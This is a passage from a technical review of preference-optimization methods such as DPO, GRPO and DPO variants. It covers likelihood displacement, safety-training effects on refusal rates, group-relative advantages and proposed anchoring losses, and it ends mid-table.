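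A difference between these datasets and the one in the refusal experiment could explain the opposite results. Zhang and colleagues note that the preferred and dispreferred responses in safety datasets typically differ sharply. Such pairs contain harmful responses, and DPO lowers their probability. In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two similar refusals.

The gains depended on which training pairs were used. After training on 30,000 pairs selected using a language model's ratings of quality and complexity, the 8-billion-parameter model was more robust on three tests, but its attack success rate on XSTest rose from 6.0% to 31.5%. With random pairs, the rate was 7.0%.

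DPO can also fit safety data without changing behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal to a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters. One attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, and another used pairs that the model had generated. None of the three stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. According to the report, the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses can look perfect during training while behaviour stays the same. The report attributes the failures to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

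A relative objective allows this outcome. If a model's refusal rate on a request rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds of refusal increase about 100-fold and the loss improves, but users still almost never see a refusal.

### How far the refusal experiment extends

The refusal experiment shows that displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training, but not how often it does. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the problem is universal, and they note that developers have used direct preference methods successfully.

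The researchers' setup probably made the effect easier to produce. The data contained only about 370 unsafe prompts and no ordinary requests. They also chose the highest of five learning rates that still reduced the training loss, which was 50 times the rate in their experiments on UltraFeedback. A developer who mixed the same pairs into a much larger dataset and used a lower learning rate might see a smaller effect, or none.

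The models were also small by current standards. The larger had 8 billion parameters, and no later before-and-after comparison used a bigger one. Larger models may represent two refusals more distinctly, which would reduce displacement, or they may start with more consistent refusals, which would produce more pairs in which both responses are refusals. None of these studies measured displacement while training a frontier model, so they provide no direct evidence about whether displacement has made such a model less safe.

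### Choosing pairs for safety training

Generating more responses before choosing two helps avoid pairs of the same type. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time. Two samples include both a refusal and a non-refusal 32% of the time, compared with 59% for four samples and 83% for eight. Extra samples don't help with a request that the model always refuses, but such a request may not need more training.

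Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that this kind of selection can work well. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and several sources of responses. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted any response without a standard refusal phrase. The table shows averages over the six models:

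| Source of the pairs | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| The dataset's original pairs | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| The dataset's preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |

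GPT-4o rated all six models safest when they were trained on their own responses, but by the measure based on refusal phrases, training on responses from the pool of 11 models gave safer results. Models trained on their own responses apparently gave fewer extremely harmful answers even though they refused less often. Wang and colleagues do not give attack rates from before DPO, so their results compare data sources but don't show whether any of them made a model less safe than it was before.

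These results seem to conflict with the refusal experiment, in which training on pairs of the model's own responses did damage and training on gold pairs from other models did not. The difference may come from how the pairs were selected. Razin and colleagues took only two samples per prompt and usually got two refusals, while Wang and colleagues took several and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

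The worst sources in the table also let the model satisfy the loss by learning to recognize where a response came from, because the preferred response always came from somewhere else and the dispreferred one always came from the model itself. The gold pairs lacked this flaw because other models had written both responses. With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell the preferred responses from the dispreferred ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues tried to remove obvious differences between the sources by matching the responses' lengths, cleaning up their formatting or matching their relevance to the prompt. None of these changes helped much. The attack rate in the test was 51% before them and between 49% and 60% after.

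Pairs can therefore be too similar or differ in the wrong way. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that DPO learns little from nearly identical responses and that, once the two differ enough, making the dispreferred one worse adds little. The refusal experiment suggests that training on pairs of similar responses can even be harmful. But selecting only the pairs with the largest differences isn't safe either. When Zhang and colleagues did this, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% when they also favoured variety among the pairs.

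Training pairs can be selected for both difference and variety without losing much safety. On Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 pairs chosen this way, 11.6% of the total, achieved about 95% of the full dataset's robustness gain. On Gemma3-1B, they did better than the full dataset. The CHES filter kept a smaller share of a far smaller dataset, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it would help with general instruction following.

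Some developers now use absolute scores to choose their pairs. For the safety data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt, and another language model scored their safety from 1 to 5. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and kept the pair only if the highest score was above 3 and the two scores differed by at least 1.

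The minimum score removes pairs in which both responses are clearly unsafe, such as scores of 2 and 1. The required difference removes ties. But a pair with scores of 5 and 4 still passes, and both of its responses could be refusals. Requiring the lower score to be 2 or less would exclude that pair, but also comparisons that teach the model to give a more helpful safe answer.

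## Do rankings and group-relative reinforcement learning share the problem?

Ranking several responses instead of two doesn't determine the absolute level of their scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Plackett-Luce loss either. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the update in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training models to reason. However, GRPO trains on responses the model has just generated, so a bad response that becomes common will soon be sampled and receive a low reward.

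### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of G responses, typically 4 to 16. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward r_i. GRPO then computes the group-relative advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. The update raises the log probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. PPO uses a separate network to predict the expected reward, and GRPO saves the cost of that network by using the group's mean instead.

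Three groups with very different rewards can produce the same advantages:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9, −8, −8, −7 | −8 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 7.9, 8, 8, 8.1 | 8 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

GRPO therefore reinforces the least bad of four bad answers as strongly as the best of four good ones. Subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes their scale. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The advantages in the last row then shrink to −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, but the first two rows still match. With only two responses per group, the division makes the advantages +1 and −1 however much the rewards differ, so they carry no more information than a win-or-loss label.

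### Why the missing level matters less than in DPO

Subtracting a constant c from every reward changes individual updates but not their average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The group's mean isn't quite a constant, since it includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. Without the division, GRPO therefore still pushes the policy towards a higher expected reward, and the baseline doesn't change which policy is best.

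Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If a model passes a test with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division replaces the objective p with 2 arcsin √p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO maximizes a quantity that always rises with the chance of a correct answer. On a single prompt, the goal is therefore still to raise p. But updates for different prompts change the same parameters, so their relative weights matter. In large groups, the division gives a problem the model solves 1% of the time about five times the weight of one it solves half the time.

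The larger difference from DPO is that GRPO samples fresh responses during training. In the earlier four-response example, policy Q satisfied the DPO loss while complying with a dangerous request 83% of the time. Eight samples from Q would include both harmful compliance and some other response 77% of the time. When they did, and the reward model gave harmful compliance the lowest score, GRPO would make it less likely, whatever the absolute level of the scores.

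### When fresh samples don't correct the policy

Sampling can't correct a response that hardly ever appears. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns up in only 0.08% of groups of eight samples.

Rare correct answers can also become less likely. Suppose a common correct answer has a probability of 50%, a wrong one 45% and a rare correct one 5%, and each has its own softmax input. If a group contains only the first two, an update might raise the common answer's input by 1 and lower the wrong one's by 1. The rare correct answer then falls from 5% to 3.2%, although it was not penalized. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that groups of intermediate size are the most likely to change the policy while missing rare correct answers. In this example, the chance of that is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for 4, 66% for 8 and 19% for 32. In the smallest groups, all answers often receive the same reward,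 so there is no update, while the largest groups usually include the rare answer.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found a similar pattern in a trained model by comparing the probabilities of correct solutions to 800 problems before and after GRPO. Solutions that were already likely tended to gain probability, but the least likely correct ones almost never did.

Sampling also fails to correct the model's behavior when the reward model is wrong. If the reward model overrates a new kind of response, that response gets a positive advantage, becomes more common and gets reinforced more often. Eisenstein and colleagues found that similar reward models often give their highest score to different responses from the same 16, which suggests that such errors are hard to rule out.

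Sometimes the model has no good answer within reach. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of failures has equal rewards and doesn't change the policy. Graded rewards are riskier because some failures score higher than others. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, propose replacing the mean with a baseline that never falls below a fixed threshold for correctness:

$$b = \max(r_{\text{correct}},\ \bar r)$$

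With a threshold of 0, the rewards −9, −8, −8 and −7 become the advantages, so the update makes all four bad answers less likely. The baseline for the good group is still its mean, 8. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of candidate solutions from −2 to 2. Models that they trained on coding with this baseline did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and models that they trained on mathematics with it did better on coding.

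However, reinforcing a bad answer in one group is not necessarily a mistake on average. If every group's mean is below the threshold, the new baseline is a constant, and the average update has the same direction as GRPO's would without the division. Any benefit on such prompts must come from individual updates, not their average. Lowering the probability of all four answers also doesn't determine which other responses become more likely.

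Secondary rewards can cause a related problem. If four answers are all wrong but a small bonus favours brevity, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that advantage as large as if the bonus had been large. *EFRame* (2025) uses pass-or-fail rewards wherever possible for this reason.

### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. With pass-or-fail rewards, the chance of such a silent group is

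$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all answers in a group of eight get the same reward is 0.8% if the model solves the problem half the time, 43% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 92% if it solves it 1% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* puts the overall rate for groups of eight at 44%, which closely matches logged training data.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of a problem's difficulty. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, groups of eight with mixed results have an average success rate of 17.6%, because the groups with no successes have dropped out. This makes the baseline too high, so correct answers get too little credit. On easy problems the baseline is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation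 doesn't remove the bias. The researchers adjust the advantages using a running estimate of the model's ability, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

The bias exists only within the groups that remain. Without the division, leaving out silent groups and randomly drawing new prompts doesn't change the average direction of training, because silent groups contribute nothing to an update. The improvement may therefore come from giving hard problems more weight, which could help even if there were no bias to correct.

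Silent groups become more common as models improve. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
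| GRPO with three imaginary rewards of zero per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The imaginary zeros lower the baseline, so eight correct answers all get the same positive advantage. This restores the information that every answer was good, but it helped only the smaller model, and the larger one did worse than with ordinary GRPO. The wrong solutions that the model was told to write worked better at both sizes. They gave the model examples of reasoning to avoid, while the zeros only reinforced what it already did.

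### Correct answers that barely gain probability

Under DPO, pushing down one response can also lower the probability of similar ones. GRPO can have the same side effect, even though it trains on fresh samples. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, named the result lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when the log probability of a correct response falls, or rises by less than a small amount ε. Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement includes only falls.

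The researchers tested three small models on mathematics problems, generating eight responses to each and keeping the problems that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each problem, they restored the original model, applied one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log probability of the correct responses. Some correct responses gained very little, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average fell on a substantial share of the problems. Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger on many problems, which shows that the penalties on wrong answers had been limiting the increase in the probability of correct ones.

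The smallest gains occurred on problems where a wrong response was nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. In one example, both responses correctly list the primes below 30, but the wrong one ends its list of odd numbers at 27 and leaves 29 out of the final set. GRPO penalizes every token of that response, including the correct steps. A score based on the similarity of hidden embeddings, which extends Razin and colleagues' analysis to groups, helped predict which problems were affected. For the DeepSeek model, it identified 5 of the 10 worst-affected problems in a set of 57, compared with 1.75 expected by chance.

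Removing all the penalties (negative advantages) lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8, even though the likelihood of correct answers rose more without them. The researchers instead reduced the penalty only on tokens that their formula identified as harmful to the correct responses, which raised the average to 41.9.

Their method also beat GRPO on the other models, but the evidence is weak. The largest gain, from 33.9 to 36.3 for Qwen2.5-3B, came from the two smallest tests, where it was equivalent to one more problem out of 30 and five more out of 40. The new method did slightly worse on the other three tests combined. The single-update experiments give stronger evidence that the effect exists than the benchmark scores give that removing it helps.

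### Collapse in search agents

The effect may be more serious in models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models tested, and the reward fell to zero.

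They describe three phases in one run. At first, the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed while rewards rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly while rewards kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. After step 120, it dropped sharply, the updates became extremely large, and training collapsed.

The researchers repeated the single-update test at different stages of training, using the first 50 training questions and discarding those whose responses all had the same result. Between steps 120 and 140, the likelihood of correct responses fell for more than half of the remaining questions.

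Wrong responses increasingly began with good searches, and by step 140, the first query in about 60% of them retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized those queries because the final answer was wrong. The penalties lowered token probabilities, and since unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, later penalties were stronger and lowered the probabilities further. The researchers call this cycle a death spiral. Search results add to the problem because the model didn't write them, and it gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading them.

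Fresh sampling doesn't guarantee recovery from such a collapse. If every sampled response to a prompt fails, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so GRPO has no signal to move the model back toward useful answers.

The proposed fix penalizes any fall in the log probability of responses with zero or positive advantages. It applies only when a whole action, such as a query, has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. A weak penalty delayed the collapse of one model from about step 200 to step 220, and a penalty 20 times as strong prevented it. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the average share of exact matches rose from 35.0% with GRPO to 48.0% with the fix for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the instruction-tuned version. The GRPO scores came from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, so they don't include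 the damage from the collapse.

The results show that limiting the fall in likelihood stabilizes training, but they don't show that the fall is the only cause of collapse. The penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could itself stabilize training. Earlier work attributed the collapse to differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them.

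### What dividing by the standard deviation loses

Graded rewards contain information about the size of a difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 because it divides by each group's standard deviation. If the smaller differences are mostly noise, the policy learns from noise as strongly as from a real difference in quality. The researchers replaced the division with a fixed multiplier of 6. In one diagnostic run, the reward then rose faster and reached a higher peak than with the division.

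*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found, on separate tests, that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the noise problem. With the division, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, other things being equal.

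The division helps when rewards are reliable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing adapts the step size to each prompt. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts and pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* reports that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. A rare success on a hard problem is informative if the check is accurate, but a small gap between two reward-model scores may not be.

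### Tournaments between samples

Some developers discard the scores and rank the sampled responses against each other. *ArenaRL* (2026) does this on the grounds that separate scores for open-ended tasks are unstable. In its most thorough format, a judge compares every pair, and a response's reward is its share of wins. That takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses, so the method also uses formats that need fewer comparisons, such as knockout tournaments.

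*ArenaFlow* (2026) converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards and then applies GRPO's formula. Four responses always get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether they are excellent, terrible or almost identical. The table compares what the different methods ignore in the rewards of a group of three or more:

| Method | Added constant | Multiplication by a positive number | Any order-preserving change |
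|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Ignored | Detected | Detected in general |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | Ignored | Ignored | Detected in general |
| Rank the responses | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

A tournament can detect differences that separate scores miss. If a judge gives eight good essays 8 out of 10 each, the scores give GRPO no training signal, but direct comparisons may still find the best essay. However, a tournament will also rank eight equally good essays, and training will then reinforce whichever one wins by chance.

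*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that this extra signal can help with long-form writing. After one epoch, the model trained with its best tournament format scored 52.28 on a separate evaluation, compared with 46.25 for pairwise comparison, but a format with larger matches scored 42.60. The training reward can't show which version is improving, because better responses also face better opponents and the average win rate within a group stays at 50%.

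Comparing responses with new samples from the current policy can work better than using a fixed set of comparisons. In the earlier voting example, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons scored B highest, although 60% of people preferred A to B. In a tournament, B also wins most often while the policy mostly produces C, because everyone prefers B to C. As the policy produces C less often, more of the comparisons are between A and B, and A wins most of those. But if preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can keep moving from one response to another.

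A win rate also breaks the rule that subtracting the group's mean is harmless, because that rule assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the other samples. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive what happens without this assumption. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect, and ext(y) the total reward that the other responses can expect when y is in the group. For a group of K responses, GRPO without the division trains on average as if the reward for y were

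$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

To raise the group's average reward, training would need to add ext(y). GRPO instead subtracts a fraction of ext(y), so it rewards a response for lowering the others' rewards.

This does little harm when the reward is only a win rate, since the aim is to beat the other samples. But it matters when developers add a win-rate bonus to an absolute reward. With groups of K samples, GRPO makes the bonus K/(K − 1) times as strong as it would be without a baseline, which doubles it for groups of two and raises it by 14% for groups of eight.

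The effect can cancel a reward for variety. With two samples, both receive the same bonus for being different, so the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to match the distribution of survey answers in different countries. With groups of two, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and on 97% of the test questions, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. Larger groups reduced the error only to 0.18. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the error to about 0.08 at every group size.

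Team-GRPO corrects the objective for rewards such as variety, but it can't recover an absolute level from win rates, because the average win rate is the same for every policy. Developers would need to include something outside the group, such as a fixed reference answer or the option to reject every response. *ArenaFlow* uses an additional response to seed its tournament, but the current policy generates that response, so the standard changes as the policy does.

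## Does it help to hold up the preferred response?

A preference loss does not fix the absolute probability of any response, and the simplest way to add such a constraint is to use the responses already in the dataset. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many changes to DPO meant to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely. Most succeed, and some also raise benchmark scores, but none determines how a model divides the remaining probability among unlabelled responses.

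Let Δ_w and Δ_l be the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses since the start of training. The DPO loss for one record is then

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l)$$

Most of the anchors below break the loss's shift invariance by adding a term or changing a weight.

### Adding a supervised term

The most direct anchor also trains the model to imitate the preferred response:

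$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l) - \alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

If training halves the probabilities of both responses, the first term stays the same and the second rises by 0.69α. Pang and colleagues used a term like the second in their mathematics experiment, and adding one also prevented the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed. *Rethinking DPO* lists the developers of Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model from 2024, among the early users of such a term.

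The difficulty is choosing α. The total weight on raising the preferred response is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta_l - \beta\Delta_w) + \alpha$$

With β at 0.1 and α at 1, DPO's gradient has a weight of 0.05 at the start and less as the gap between the responses widens, while the supervised term's weight stays at 1. Training therefore becomes mostly imitation of the preferred responses. *Rethinking DPO* maps the loss for a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 40% and the dispreferred one 10%. With α at 0.1 or below, the loss still behaved like DPO's. With α at 1, it favoured making the preferred response more likely, and with α at 10, it moved the policy far from the reference model.

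The same paper trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The supervised term pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and that of the dispreferred ones towards 0%, and the model moved far from the reference, as it did under DPO. Training for so many epochs on so little data encourages memorization, so a normal run would probably show a milder effect.

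### Penalizing a fall below the starting level

Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective anchor, DPO-Positive (DPOP), in the February 2024 paper that reported falling preferred likelihoods. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \lambda\beta\max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, so DPOP breaks the shift invariance only below that level. There, it puts 1 + λ times as much weight on raising the preferred response as on lowering the dispreferred one. In the earlier example with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the preferred response stopped falling once its relative weight exceeded 1.25, so any λ above 0.25 would be enough. (*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation DPOP for an unrelated method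 that penalizes a response outside the pair.)

Even with the penalty, the loss can approach zero when the preferred response is very unlikely, because −βΔ_l grows without limit as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, and so outweighs any finite penalty. *Rethinking DPO* also tested DPOP on four prompts with four possible responses each, two of them unlabelled. Both DPO and DPOP left some unlabelled responses too likely. On one prompt, DPOP kept the preferred response almost exactly at its starting probability and mainly lowered the dispreferred one, so the unlabelled responses must have gained nearly all the probability that the dispreferred response lost.

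The paper's own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from pushing the dispreferred response down. It replaces that response's probability with an average of its current and reference probabilities:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\tfrac12\pi(y_l\mid x)+\tfrac12\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

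The average can't fall below half of the reference probability, so the loss can be lower than at the start only if the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. That is a strict limit for a long response, since halving a probability lowers its logarithm by only 0.69, compared with average falls of 48 to 59 in the refusal experiment. However, the guarantee covers a single pair, and training on many pairs can lower the average loss while some pairs get worse.

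### Giving the two responses unequal weights

DPO-Shift, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the dispreferred response's term by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l)$$

Adding an amount c to both log probabilities now raises the difference by (1 − f)βc, so making both responses more likely lowers the loss. In the gradient example, the preferred response's probability stops falling when f is below 0.8, but the dispreferred response's probability rises too when f is below about 0.56.

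Yang and colleagues show that this creates a trade-off. After one small step, the preferred response's log probability under DPO-Shift differs from its value under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨s_w, s_l⟩. The gap between the two responses' log probabilities differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²). For Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the first expression was positive for 71.4% of the pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so lowering f usually makes the preferred response more likely and the gap smaller. In the gradient example, lowering f from 1 to 0.75 changes the growth rate of the preferred response's log probability from −1 to +0.25 and that of the gap from 3 to 2.

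MT-Bench scores suggest that a very low f costs more than it gains:

| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Of the settings tested, including schedules that varied f during training, 7 of 16 beat DPO on Llama and 3 of 16 did on Qwen, so the best scores may be partly due to chance. In a separate test, a judge model usually preferred DPO-Shift's answers to DPO's when f was close to 1. But the judge also saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider how close each answer was to it, which favours a method designed to keep that answer likely.

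ACPO, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026 for models that answer questions about images, adjusts f during training. Write r_w = βΔ_w and r_l = βΔ_l for the implicit rewards. The method sets a target gap τ of 0.1 for every token in the two responses and computes

$$f = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}$$

limiting the result to between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose the two responses have 40 tokens in total, so τ is 4. With rewards of +1 and −1, the gap is still below the target and f is 0.95. With rewards of +2 and −4, the gap has passed the target and f falls to 0.5, which weakens the push against the dispreferred response.

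ACPO is therefore the same as DPO-Shift with f at 0.95 until a pair reaches its target. For long responses, the two may hardly differ even after that, because the target for a 200-token response is 20, and at a difference of 20 the logistic loss produces almost no updates. The adjustable weight should matter most for short responses.

ACPO kept the preferred response more likely without narrowing the gap. On InternVL3-14B, the preferred reward ended near +10, compared with +2 under DPO, and the gap was about 30 instead of 27. The score on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, was 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO. The results on POPE, the test for reporting objects that aren't in an image, are harder to interpret:

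| Training | POPE, 14 billion parameters | POPE, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| IPO | 88.7 | 85.6 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

On the larger model, a fixed weight and IPO both did nearly as well as ACPO. IPO barely changed the preferred response's reward, so raising that reward wasn't necessary to avoid DPO's loss of accuracy on this model. On the smaller model, only ACPO avoided the loss. The 320,000 training pairs are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

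Reward calibration leaves the loss itself unchanged, including its shift invariance, and rescales the updates instead. Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, set the ratio of the two weights to

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

so the response with the longer gradient gets the smaller weight. In the gradient example the ratio is 1.5, which raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one. The same is true of any small step on a single pair, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In practice the method estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer and smooths the ratio over many steps, so it follows the rule only approximately.

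Calibration helped most where ordinary training had failed. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Uncalibrated DPO had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would score. Several other losses averaged around 36 without calibration, so calibration only brought DPO about level with them. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, and the standard errors on two of the benchmarks were about 3 points.

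### Setting a target for each response

A loss can also specify how far each response should move. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to a preference loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \left(\Delta_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5, so the preferred response should become about 148 times more likely and the dispreferred one about 148 times less likely. The squared errors penalize moving too far, so they fix the scale of the changes as well as their level. But the targets are the same for every pair, even when both responses are excellent or both are harmful. Reward models trained on targets of 1 and 0 have the same weakness.

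In experiments on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the preferred response's implicit reward fell below zero under DPO and stayed positive under Cal-DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 28.1% before training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. But training with a hinge loss on the gap alone reached 33.7%, so most of the improvement over DPO was possible without absolute targets.

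Noise contrastive alignment, also from 2024, treats each response as a separate classification problem. For a preference pair, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The first two terms pull the preferred reward in opposite directions and balance when it equals log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, that makes the preferred response about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the reference model. The last term pushes the dispreferred response down without limit. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) emphasizes that the approach can also learn from numerical rewards, which contain absolute information that a comparison lacks.

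*KTO* (2024) dispenses with pairs and needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Leaving out the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the losses are

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - z_0)\big)\ \text{(desirable)}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta)\big)\ \text{(undesirable)}$$

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, describes this divergence as an average over the prompts in the dataset. A desirable response must therefore gain more log probability than the policy's own outputs have gained on average. KTO holds z₀ fixed during each update, so this term does not itself keep the policy near the reference model.

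KTO's push is strongest near z₀ and weakens on either side of it. With β at 0.1, a desirable response whose log probability is 50 below z₀ receives less than 3% of the maximum push. KTO therefore does little to raise a response that has already fallen far, whereas Cal-DPO's squared error pushes harder the further a response is from its target.

In its own experiments, *KTO* matched or outperformed methods that need pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual, says KTO is robust when one label is much more common because it treats the two labels separately. Separate labels can also record that every answer to a prompt is bad, but not if developers simply label each pair's winner desirable and its loser undesirable.

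Two of the papers compared several anchors on the same data. The first three rows below come from *Rethinking DPO*, and the last two from Xiao and colleagues, who had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the starting model and with the dataset's preferred answers:

| Test | DPO | DPO with supervised term | DPOP | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 (Bounded DPO) |
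| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 (Bounded DPO) |
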